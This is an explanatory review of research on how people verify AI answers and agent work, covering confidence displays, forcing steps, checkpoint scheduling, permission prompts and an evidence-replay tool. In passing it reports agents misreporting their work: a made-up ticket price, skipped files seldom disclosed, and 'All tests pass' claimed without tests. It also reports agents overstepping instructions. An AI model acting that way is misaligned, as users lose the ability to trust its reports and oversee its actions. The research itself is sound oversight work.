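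The test may also have understated the display's effect on accuracy. Many participants repeated the task themselves in the browser, which could have narrowed the difference in accuracy between the two displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. If people searched less on their own, they might gain more from the highlighted evidence, but they might also rely more on the check marks.

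Five participants still found the amount to check overwhelming, and six said the display took effort to learn. The display also did little to reveal work the agent had never done. Every participant thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task, and one pointed out that users can check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. Justifying a green check mark beside "find all the board members" would require evidence about whether the agent had left anyone out.

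The researchers made the annotations by hand. A working product would need software to write the requirements, identify the assumptions and find the evidence, and that software would make errors of its own. Magentic-UI's successor, MagenticLite, still shows the agent's actions, lets the user take over and has the user approve critical steps. Microsoft Research's announcement of the new system, *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, describes interface changes to the browser and chat views but doesn't mention a panel for requirements and assumptions.

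## Verification labels and confidence displays on AI answers

The display in the check-mark study differed from the ordinary trace in several ways, so it is unclear which difference made people more confident. Experiments on chatbots and AI search have more often varied one cue at a time, such as a warning, a source link or a color that marks doubtful text, and some included thousands of people.

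Applying these results to agents is an inference. A chatbot's user usually reads the whole answer and can look up its claims, but an agent's user may read only a four-sentence summary of an hour of work and can't look up online whether the agent ran the tests.

### A health chatbot that was always wrong

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether an AI assistant's chatty manner makes people believe false information, and whether giving them a way to verify it undoes the effect. They preregistered the experiment, filing their plan before collecting data. The 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. According to McVerry's (2026) Penn State University article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, each person sent the assistant one question from a prepared set. The reply always contained something false,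 such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

The 2 × 4 design combined two chat styles with four verification conditions. Each person saw one of the eight versions, and about 60 people saw each version. Half of the versions were highly conversational. According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Век, *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), these versions recalled details from earlier in the chat, added greetings and small talk, and displayed text letter by letter as if someone were typing. The other versions had none of these features.

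| Condition | What the user could do | Trust in the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No feature | Nothing | Baseline |
| Cue | See a sign about checking, but not check | About the same as with no feature |
| Forced action | Continue only after clicking a button to check | Lower |
| Voluntary action | Click the button or skip it | Lower among those who clicked |

(Accounts of the cue differ. McVerry describes a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, and Век describes a "check this information" button that did not work.)

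People trusted the conversational assistant more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. According to Век, the chatty style did not make people think the assistant was more accurate or objective. In an earlier conference abstract about the same experiment, Liao and Sundar instead attributed the trust to a sense of social presence created by the style. The effect on trust is therefore better established than its cause. If the effect carries over to agents, a friendly "You're all set!" would be a completion cue even without a check mark.

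The cue did little to reduce trust, but checking reduced it because people who checked found the information less credible. Only 61 of the 122 people who could choose whether to check did so.

Those 61 may have been more doubtful from the start, so clicking may not have caused their lower trust. The forced condition is better evidence because the researchers assigned people to it at random. Trattner (2026) reports in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that the conditions in which people acted reduced trust in the assistant and the credibility of its information.

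The assistant was never right, however, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment can't show whether checking a true answer reassures people, or whether a verification button makes them suspicious of all answers.

### Offering a check and making one

According to Trattner, a verification feature can affect people when they see it or when they use it. A "verify" button that nobody presses can affect people only by being seen, and in Liao and Sundar's experiment, seeing a verification feature had almost no effect.

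Designers who add an optional button should therefore expect only part of the benefit of checking. Suppose that 60% of people believe a false answer if they don't check it and 20% believe it if they do. If half of them use the button, 40% end up believing the answer. Forcing everyone to check would bring that down to 20%, but everyone would also have to check the true answers. Forcing decisions in other tasks involves the same trade-off. Liao and Sundar also detected no difference in how much agency people felt when they were forced to click.

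### Disclaimers and sources in AI search

In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues studied what makes people want to check AI answers. They showed 1,417 people in Germany AI answers to questions about the 2024 European elections and asked which they would verify.

The study was a conjoint experiment, a method that market researchers use to find out which features of a product matter to buyers. The researchers varied four attributes of the answers, which were a disclaimer about verification, the cited sources, the topic and the accuracy, and recorded people's choices. Because the attributes varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one shifted the average choice. Each attribute had three or four possible values, which gave 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations.

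Neither the disclaimers nor the sources made people significantly more likely to choose to verify, compared with answers that had neither. Highly credible sources made people less likely to do so, whether or not they trusted the source. The answer's content had more influence, and people were more likely to choose to verify when they already doubted the answer's accuracy.

A credible source, such as an electoral authority, can be a good reason to check an answer less, because the answer is less likely to be wrong if it came from there. But a name under the answer doesn't show that the source supports it, and people would check just as little if the system attached the wrong source. Relying on people to check what they already doubt has a similar weakness, because they are unlikely to check plausible errors, such as the aquarium ticket price that Magentic-UI made up.

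### Colored underlines in a writing tool

Another experiment seems to contradict this one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, built an assistant for people who write about climate change. It answered questions using 162 research documents and quoted them. The researchers recruited 26 creative professionals, most with more than eight years of experience. Each person worked on a script for 20 minutes with each of two versions of the tool.

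Both versions had numbered badges that opened the source document. In one version, software also compared each quotation with the documents and underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak one. Clicking a quotation opened the document at the exact passage.

| Average per person | Plain quotations | Colored quotations | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
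| Times the pointer rested on a citation | 3.46 | 21.35 | Yes |
| Source documents opened | 1.77 | 2.58 | No |
| Sources viewed for under 30 seconds | 0.35 | 1.31 | Yes |
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 7 | 4.58 | 5.11 | Yes |

The sixfold rise in the first row is less impressive than it looks because it came entirely from the underlines, which the plain version did not have. Underlines accounted for 525 of the 555 times people pointed at a citation in the colored version. The other 30 were on the numbered badges, or 1.15 per person, which is fewer than in the plain version. An underlined quotation is a much larger target than a badge, so some of the pointing may have been accidental.

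The colors directed attention well. People pointed at each low-confidence underline nearly four times as often as at each high-confidence one. The researchers reviewed the 84 yellow and red quotations by hand and found that 79 were faulty, mostly because the model had invented them or attributed them to the wrong source.

It is less clear whether people should have trusted this version more. About 94% of the 1,340 quotations the tool generated had a strong match, so some of the added trust may have been deserved. But green meant only that the words appeared in a document, much as the padlock showed only that the connection was secure. One participant found the tool's answers about hydrogen "misleading and not factually correct." The study didn't count how many faulty quotations ended up in the scripts. It also changed three things at once (the colors, the clickable quotations and a map of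 the documents), although only six people clicked on the map.

### Why the two results differ

The findings conflict partly because of what the researchers measured. People can point at a quotation without verifying it. Opening a source was the measure closest to verification, and Xu and colleagues found no significant increase in it. With only 26 participants, the study may have missed a real increase, since 17 people opened at least one source in the colored version and 11 did in the plain version. Knor and colleagues recorded what people chose in a survey, which may differ from what people do at work.

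Cues can change survey answers, though. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed screenshots of a chatbot to 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. Half saw plain answers. The others also saw labels such as "authoritative source A" and a short warning that the answer might be incomplete, with advice to check authoritative sources and consult professionals.

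The additions raised people's intention to verify from 4.41 to 4.72 on a seven-point scale and made the answers seem slightly less trustworthy to them. Part of the increase in intention may come from people repeating advice they had just read, because the questionnaire asked whether they would prefer authoritative sources and consult professionals, as the message recommended. The researchers also gave everyone a panel of source information they could open. In the group with the additions, 42% opened it, compared with 27% of the others, but after adjustment for differences between the groups, this result was compatible with no effect.

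The kind of cue probably explains more of the difference in results than the task or the measure does. A disclaimer that appears on right and wrong answers alike gives people no reason to check one answer rather than another, just as a tick on all 100 fixes carries no information. A red underline points to a particular sentence, and being able to click through to the exact passage makes that sentence easier to check.

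*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on AI advice and concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment it describes, the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Features that make checking easier have more reliable effects, and telling people where a system tends to fail looks promising.

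Blanchard and colleagues also explain why studies in this field are hard to compare. They distinguish skepticism (recognizing that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A cue can change one without changing the others. Of the 18 studies they classify, six examined verification and only two examined skepticism, so researchers often infer that a cue made people doubt or check an answer from the decisions those people finally made.

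Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving the same writers a general disclaimer in one version and colored underlines in another, with the same clickable quotations in both. They could then count the faulty quotations left in the finished scripts to see which cue had helped.

### Links that raised trust whether or not they worked

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment in this area. A representative sample of 4,927 US adults read Google's AI answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and how willing they would be to share it. The researchers kept the text the same and varied what appeared with it.

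Adding reference links made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them. The increase was the same whether the links were valid, broken or invented. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. It also varied by subject, and was significant for only three of the nine questions.

People who saw links clicked more and spent more time than people who saw the AI answer alone, though the extra clicks are unsurprising because links give people something to click. People who saw links didn't trust answers with bad links less than answers with good ones.

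This finding complements the result from Germany, where credible sources made people less inclined to check. In both experiments, people responded more to the presence of a source than to its contents. Similarly, a link marked "test log" beside "All tests pass" might reassure an agent's user even if the log contained only text searches.

Li and Aral measured trust. Although the links were sometimes wrong, the experiment did not compare true answers with false ones, so it can't show how many false answers people accepted because of a link.

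### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is supposed to give users an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, which they would have to work out for themselves from a source link. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. Of 100 answers marked 90%, about 90 should be right. If only 75 are, the scores are overconfident.

A calibrated score makes the checking rule easy to apply, because p is 100% minus the score. In the earlier login bug example, checking is worthwhile when p is above about 0.067, so the developer should check any fix with a score below about 93%. An overconfident score leads the developer to skip worthwhile checks, as the confident message did in that example.

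If an agent gets 90 of 100 fixes right and marks all of them 90%, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone choose which fixes to check. If it instead marks 50 fixes 98% and the other 50 fixes 82%, and both scores are calibrated, there are still 10 wrong fixes, but 9 of them are in the group marked 82%. Checking only that group takes 200 minutes and saves an average of 540, a net gain of 340 minutes. Checking all 100 would gain only 200. The two sets of scores differ in what Lee and See call resolution, applied here to confidence scores.

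Users also need to know what a score measures. One writer in the study by Xu and colleagues said that seeing a "100%" confidence score increased their trust. In that tool, 100% meant that the quotation matched the document word for word, and the document could still be out of date. The scores separated sound quotations from faulty ones well, but the lower scores were not probabilities either. Yellow covered scores from 0.4 to 0.8, yet only 5 of the 84 yellow and red quotations were right, so a user who read 0.6 as a 60% chance of being right would have been far too trusting.

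### Highlighting doubtful passages

An interface can color the low-confidence parts of an answer instead of giving one confidence number. Li and Aral tested orange for low confidence, either alone or with green for high confidence. Both versions reduced trust and willingness to share compared with no highlighting, but the version with green reduced them less.

The people who saw highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the answers. They seem to have dismissed the answer instead of checking the doubtful parts. Doing so protects people from false answers but also leads them to disregard true ones. The researchers designed the cues to be independent of the information in the answers, so the experiment shows how people react to the colors, not whether accurate colors would help them find errors.

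In the writing tool, colors were associated with higher trust. The difference from the search experiment may come from the mix of colors, because orange was prominent there and nearly all the writing tool's quotations were green. The writing tool also marked mismatches that writers could confirm at once by clicking the quotation to see the original, whereas the search interface marked uncertainty attributed to a machine, with no obvious way to resolve it.

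Older work suggests that highlighting helps when it points to actual errors. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti and colleagues ran an experiment on choosing cars with AI search and found that color-coded confidence helped people spot wrong information and make better decisions.

The best-known experiment on code also predates today's agents. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers code suggestions with different kinds of highlighting. Highlighting the tokens (words or pieces of words) to which the model had assigned the lowest probability was no better than no highlighting. People finished faster and made more targeted edits when the highlighting marked the tokens that a programmer was most likely to edit.

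The probability of a token is a poor guide to errors because it reflects how predictable the wording is. A programmer could call a variable "total", "sum" or "balance", so each name may have a low probability even though all of them work. But a misunderstanding of the task can produce very predictable code. The code that ignored refunds in the billing task might contain no low-probability tokens. Similarly, "All tests pass" is a likely way to end a completion report whether or not any test has run.

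That experiment used short suggestions that a programmer could read in full. Its finding about what to highlight probably still applies, but its figures are weak evidence about an agent that changes dozens of files.

### Hedged wording

A system can also express doubt in words. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested this with people using AI search to answer medical questions. When the AI's answers began with first-person hedges like the one in the title, people agreed with the system less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

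Hedges help only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. A model that hedges every answer does no more to help users spot errors than a website with a disclaimer on every page. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between the model's actual accuracy and users' estimates of it.

For coding agents, specific hedges may be more useful. "I did not test addresses with capital letters" tells the developer what to test and can be confirmed in the action log, while "I'm fairly confident this works" doesn't identify what to check. The evidence that agents will disclose such gaps is discouraging, because agents that skipped files in OverclaimBench seldom reported it.

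### One score for a long task

A single confidence score for an agent's multi-step task doesn't show which steps are most likely to be wrong. Suppose a task has ten steps, mistakes occur independently, and any mistake spoils the result. If each step has a 97% chance of being right, the whole task has about a 74% chance of being right (0.97^10). The chance is nearly the same, about 73%, if nine steps have a 99% chance and one has an 80% chance.

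The two scores are almost the same, but the user should respond to them differently. In the task with one weak step, checking that step and correcting any mistake raises the chance of success from 73% to 91%. In the task with ten equally good steps, doing the same for any one step raises it only from 74% to 76%. In the aquarium task, the agent looked up most of the prices and guessed one, which is closer to the first case. A mark beside the guessed price would have been far more useful than a score for the final savings figure.

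Scores for each step cannot flag work the agent skipped, because an interface can attach a score or a color only to something the agent did or wrote. If an agent reviewing a folder never opens 40 of the files, its report has no passage about them to highlight, and every sentence in it could still deserve a high score.

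## Making users stop and decide before accepting a result

Users can ignore a label or a confidence score. Some interfaces therefore add friction, a step users must complete before accepting a result, such as making their own choice first or writing a reason. People may accept fewer wrong results when they have to complete these steps. But the steps also take time when the result is right, and people learn to click through steps they see often.

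### Cognitive forcing

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed "cognitive forcing" from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's snap judgment. They suspected that people rarely weigh each AI suggestion and instead form a general view of how competent the AI is. If so, adding an explanation might only make the AI seem more competent.

Participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals. In the rest, it suggested replacing a different one. The analysis covered 199 people and six designs.

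| Design | When the AI's suggestion appeared |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | Never |
| Explanation | At once, with an explanation |
| Uncertainty | At once, with an explanation and, if the AI was unsure, a confidence figure |
| On demand (forcing) | After the person clicked a button to see it |
| Update (forcing) | After the person had made a choice, which they could then change |
| Wait (forcing) | After 30 seconds |

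When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the explanation and uncertainty designs and 48% of the time with the three forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI got 49% of the same meals right, so the bad advice still lowered accuracy.

The forcing designs didn't improve results overall. People picked the right ingredient for 57% of all meals with those designs and 56% with the other two AI designs. They did much better with forcing on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse on the rest. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a drop from about 72% to 67% on those meals. Some people apparently rejected good advice or never asked for it.

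People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). On average they also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences were not statistically significant. The main evidence for a trade-off is correlational. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking. Among them, the share who got both ingredients right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

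Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so it is unclear whether one works best. The update design would be hard to use with an agent, because fixing the login bug first and then comparing answers would defeat the purpose of delegating it. But a developer could write down beforehand what a successful login should look like.

### Choosing when to stop a long task

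An agent may take dozens of steps, so a designer also has to choose when to pause it for the user to check. *When Should Users Check?* began with a study of eight people supervising agents on five tasks. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. When the final result was wrong, participants usually read from the beginning until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point.

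The most common error was a mismatch between the actions the agent reported and what the screen showed. In one hotel search, the action list read "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed July 9 selected.

The researchers turned this pattern into a model that places checks so as to minimize the user's expected time. Each step k has a probability p_k of being right, and after one wrong step everything that follows is wrong too. Suppose the user has confirmed the work up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to a correct result is:

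T(i, j) = confirmation time + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnosis + correction + redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. P(no error) is the product of the probabilities p for those steps. P(first error at m) is the chance that every step before m was right and m was wrong. Diagnosis means inspecting steps i + 1 to m, and redo means running steps m to j again. V(k) is the expected time remaining after step k if the remaining checks are in the best places. The program starts from the last step, where V is zero, and works backward to find the best next check from every earlier point. The formula omits the time for each step's first run because it is the same under any schedule.

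Suppose a shopping task has eight steps of 20 seconds each. Confirming the work takes 10 seconds and inspecting one step takes 3. The agent picks the wrong item at step 2 and makes no other mistake. The time to explain the correction is the same either way, so the table leaves it out.

| Added time | Check after step 8 only | Checks after steps 4 and 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirming, including again after the redo | 20 s | 30 s |
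| Inspecting steps 1 and 2 | 6 s | 6 s |
| Redoing steps | 140 s (steps 2–8) | 60 s (steps 2–4) |
| Total | 166 s | 96 s |

The extra check saves 70 seconds because the agent doesn't build four more steps on the wrong item. If the only mistake is at step 8, the two schedules finish within 2 seconds of each other. If there is no mistake, the extra check wastes 10 seconds.

The best number of checks therefore depends heavily on the agent's reliability. In a simulated 16-step task, the model put a check after nearly every step when each step had a 70% chance of being right. The number of checks fell quickly once reliability passed 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained. When four steps in the middle were less reliable, the checks clustered there.

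The model assumes that a user who checks a wrong result will notice the error, but in the researchers' preliminary study, people failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. The model also counts only time, so with a 99% reliable agent it would schedule no checks before the end, even if one step permanently deleted a customer's files. The paper suggests that future versions add mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's accuracy.

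### Testing the schedule

The researchers then tested the model's schedule on 48 people from a university community. A simulated agent shopped from a list (8 steps), edited an image (12 steps) and played the cooking video game Overcooked (16 steps). Everyone did each kind of task twice with different content, once with the scheduled checks and once with a check only at the end.

Intermediate checks cut average completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. They saved about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% longer when it came late. Each confirmation took 38% less time on average, since people had to consider only the most recent steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred the single check at the end. Most disagreed that the extra checks had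 disrupted their work.

The researchers set the errors and the agent's timing in advance, which made the two schedules comparable but also favored frequent checks. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error. At the step accuracies used to set the schedule, 87.5% to 93%, only about one run in three would succeed without help. Checks would save less time with a more reliable agent, because fewer of them would turn up an error.

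The results also cover time and preference, not how many errors people missed. They show that stopping early can make repairs faster, but not that it leads people to reject wrong final results they would otherwise have accepted.

People did not always want checks on the tasks where the agent failed. One participant wanted frequent checks for something elaborate like planning a trip, but only a final check for adding groceries to a cart. Many participants considered the shopping task trivial, although agents often failed at it. Scheduling checks according to real error rates may therefore annoy people most on tasks that look easy.

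### Asking for a written reason

The strongest evidence that making users stop and decide can improve their judgment comes from *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), a randomized experiment in a university data science course. Students spent 20 minutes writing a short research proposal, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and the other four had deliberate flaws: an invented or misused theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty interpretation of possible results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal.

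The researchers assigned 65 students to accept or reject each of eight suggestions and write a brief reason every time. Another 65 made the same decisions without giving reasons. The remaining 66 first chose whether to accept all, some or none of the suggestions, as in many commercial writing tools. Five students did not finish, leaving groups of 64, 65 and 62.

| | Accept all, some or none | Separate decisions | Separate decisions with reasons |
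| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted all eight suggestions | 32% | 31% | 16% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | Not analyzed | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | Not analyzed | 81% | 86% |

(A configuration error stopped students in the first group who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so only their first choice is usable.)

Requiring reasons made students better at telling good suggestions from bad. The gap between their acceptance of sound and flawed suggestions grew from 16 percentage points to 45. Their acceptance of sound suggestions did not fall, so they had not simply become more suspicious. But making eight separate decisions had little effect by itself, since about as many students accepted everything as in the group that could do so with one choice. All three groups saw a notice that AI-generated content can include mistakes.

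Among students who did not accept everything, the median time spent deciding was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 seconds without, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. With reasons, the average student accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion out of four. The extra time may be worthwhile for an important proposal but not for a casual email.

Many of the reasons were shallow. Students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote things like "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", which anyone could write without examining the suggestion. Fourteen students mentioned that the invented theory was factually wrong, but 18 gave as their only reason for rejecting it that it did not support their argument. Students who reject a theory only for that reason could accept the next invented one if it agrees with them.

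Tao and colleagues can't separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of spending longer on each decision. The request for reasons may also have led students to suspect that some suggestions were bad. A comparison group that wrote something equally long but unrelated to the quality of the suggestions would help separate these explanations. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally see, and the exercise was ungraded. Students also answered the request only eight times, in one sitting, so the study can't show whether they would still write useful reasons after a hundred requests.

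### Why people stop reading prompts

Habituation means that people respond less to something when it keeps recurring without consequence. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, summarize earlier research showing that people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly. Studies of permission requests on Android phones also found that users' attention and understanding were limited. After fifty harmless prompts, people have little reason to read the next one, and a dangerous request usually appears in the same box with the same button.

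Coding agents can produce many such prompts because they may ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue". *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tests a more selective permission system. Only 3 of its 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. Using that option also removes later chances to catch a mistake.

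Reading the approval prompt may not help much either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 31 of them the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command can do anything the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Users tend to see more detail, such as a preview of the changes, only when they approve file edits or whole plans.

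Asking users for approval less often does not guarantee that they make better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For a third group, a model reviewed the actions.

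The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among people with rules than among people who decided on every action. People with rules set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions still came back to them. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show that fewer prompts made people less careful. Some people may also have been happy for the assistant to do more than they had asked.

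### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. It argues that a rate this high suggests many people approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a user is careful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves 990 of them, or 99%, and a person who never reads anything approves 100%. A reviewer who rejects 30 harmless requests and misses all 10 dangerous ones approves 97%, which looks more cautious than the perfect reviewer's rate. The much higher rejection rate for plans is also ambiguous, because people may read plans more closely, or plans may need changes more often than single commands.

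A better test uses requests that researchers know are dangerous. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, described earlier, testers refused only 13.6% of the commands overall, while an automated check blocked 89%. The commands were clearly dangerous, so uninformative wording probably doesn't explain most of the misses.

Even early in the session, more than four in five testers approved the command, so habituation during the session doesn't explain most of the approvals either. These testers may have brought the habit from other software, or they may not have cared what happened in a test environment. Refusals did become rarer as sessions went on, which fits habituation, but people who had seen many prompts may also have worked differently from those who had seen only a few.

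Users often bypass permission prompts, so an interface that interrupts them too often can end up not stopping them at all. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

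Users answer permission prompts before an action, to decide whether it is safe, so the prompts are only indirect evidence about how people accept finished work. But like those prompts, a mandatory "approve result" button after every task would be weak if users could press it without looking at the result. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 63 people about a literature-review tool that requires human approval at several stages. Twenty-two said they would trust its summaries and reports without additional human checking. The survey did not measure how people behaved at the checkpoints.

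### Where a stop is worth adding

Designers can save people's attention for the decisions that need it by removing routine approval prompts. One way is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage it can do, and skip the prompts there. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Another way is to have software review each action, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, because that many blocks are a sign that something has gone wrong.

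Automated checks also make mistakes. In an early test on 52 real cases where an agent overstepped its instructions, Anthropic's check missed 17%. The company still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

The remaining stops belong where an error is likely, serious or hard to undo. A check after the first few steps of a long task can catch a misunderstanding before the agent builds on it. A stop before a payment or a permanent deletion can be worthwhile even when the agent is usually right. By the checking rule, if 1% of deletions are wrong and each mistake wastes ten hours, a two-minute check that catches half of them saves an average of three minutes per deletion.

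The choice of question also matters. Users can easily answer "Continue?" without inspecting anything, and they can answer "Why do you accept this?" with "it's reasonable". For the hotel search, a better question would be "Which check-in date does the booking page show?", with the agent's own account hidden until the user answers. A user who looks at the page will see July 9, while one who assumes that the agent followed instructions will answer July 4, and the interface can then point out the mismatch.

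None of these experiments tested such questions, and people could resent them if they appeared often. The questions also make sense only when software can't reliably answer them itself. If a program can read the date on the booking page, it should compare that date with the one requested and interrupt the user only when they differ. But in the same hotel task, the agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and only the user could decide whether that was a mistake.

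## Showing the evidence behind "done"

A user can verify a check-in date in seconds if the interface displays the booking page. Usually the user has to search for that page in a long trace or follow a link to a website that no longer looks as it did when the agent was there. In *HANSEL*, Yujin Zhang, Yeonju Hwang and Daye Nam describe a system of the same name that picks out the few pages behind a web agent's answer and reopens them with the agent's settings in place.

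### From a long run to a few pages

The researchers' main example is a request for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on Apartments.com. The agent has to enter the city, apply a student filter and sort the results by price. If it answers "10 Ferris St" and links to the site, the link may open a page without those settings. The user would then have to repeat the search to find out whether the agent missed a cheaper place. A screenshot would show the settings, but the user couldn't scroll down or change anything.

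HANSEL replays the agent's clicks, filters and scrolling in a live browser window and highlights the relevant parts in red. In one run, the agent had chosen the right filter and sort order but searched in Highland Park instead of Detroit. The user can spot the wrong location, replace it with "Detroit" and get the right results without setting up the search again. But a live page can change after the agent's visit. If someone lists a cheaper apartment an hour later, a correct answer will look wrong.

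The researchers labeled 96 recorded runs by hand to find out how much of a run a user needs to see. They counted a step as evidence if a user would need it to trace or verify the answer. The average run had 12.26 steps, of which 3.09 (25%) were evidence. The agents visited an average of 5.18 pages per run, of which 2.20 were evidence. Most of the other steps were loading home pages, failed clicks and fruitless searches.

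In HANSEL, a language model reads the request, the answer and the whole run, then selects the evidence pages. By the researchers' labels, 80.2% of the pages it selected were evidence (precision), and it found 86.3% of all evidence pages (recall). These rates imply that it selected 182 of the 211 evidence pages and added 45 pages that users didn't need. Of the 532 passages it marked for highlighting, 446 were valid. Some of the others weren't on the page, because the model had mistaken reasoning for page content.

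### What a missing page does to a user's judgment

An unnecessary page takes the user a few seconds to look at, but leaving out a needed page can lead to the wrong decision. If the display leaves out the page with the Highland Park search and shows only the listing for 10 Ferris St, the address and price look fine and the user accepts a wrong answer. A user who can't see the search may also reject a good answer when the agent did search correctly. The 29 missed pages could affect as many as 29 of the 96 runs.

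HANSEL also instructs its model to leave out abandoned plans and pages that blocked the agent, such as login screens. That keeps the display short, but someone pricing an aquarium pass might want to know that the agent couldn't open the aquarium's own website and got the price elsewhere. These omissions don't lower the recall figure, because the researchers' labels excluded the same kinds of pages.

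An empty display can make it obvious that an answer has no evidence behind it. One task asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia, and the agent answered from its training data, so HANSEL would have no evidence pages to show. But the display would look the same if the agent had visited the right page and the model had failed to identify it as evidence, so users also need the action log and a count of the pages the agent opened.

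### Faster checks, with no clear gain in accuracy

The researchers tested HANSEL with 14 people from a university. Each person checked eight answers from web agents, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary display of the answer and source links. Both displays included the step-by-step trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had five minutes per task to submit the correct answer, either by accepting the agent's or finding a better one.

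| Measure | Ordinary display | HANSEL | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time, correctly completed tasks only | 167.7 seconds | 130.4 seconds | Yes |
| Effort, correctly completed tasks only (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.89 | Yes |
| Correct final answers | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) | No |
| Correct when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 | Not tested separately |
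| Correct when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 | Not tested separately |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 | Yes |

(The counts follow from the published percentages.)

The first row covers only the 88 tasks that participants got right, so it could leave out people who were quick because they were careless. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on all 112 tasks. The estimated saving was almost the same, at 45 seconds compared with 43 for the correct tasks alone.

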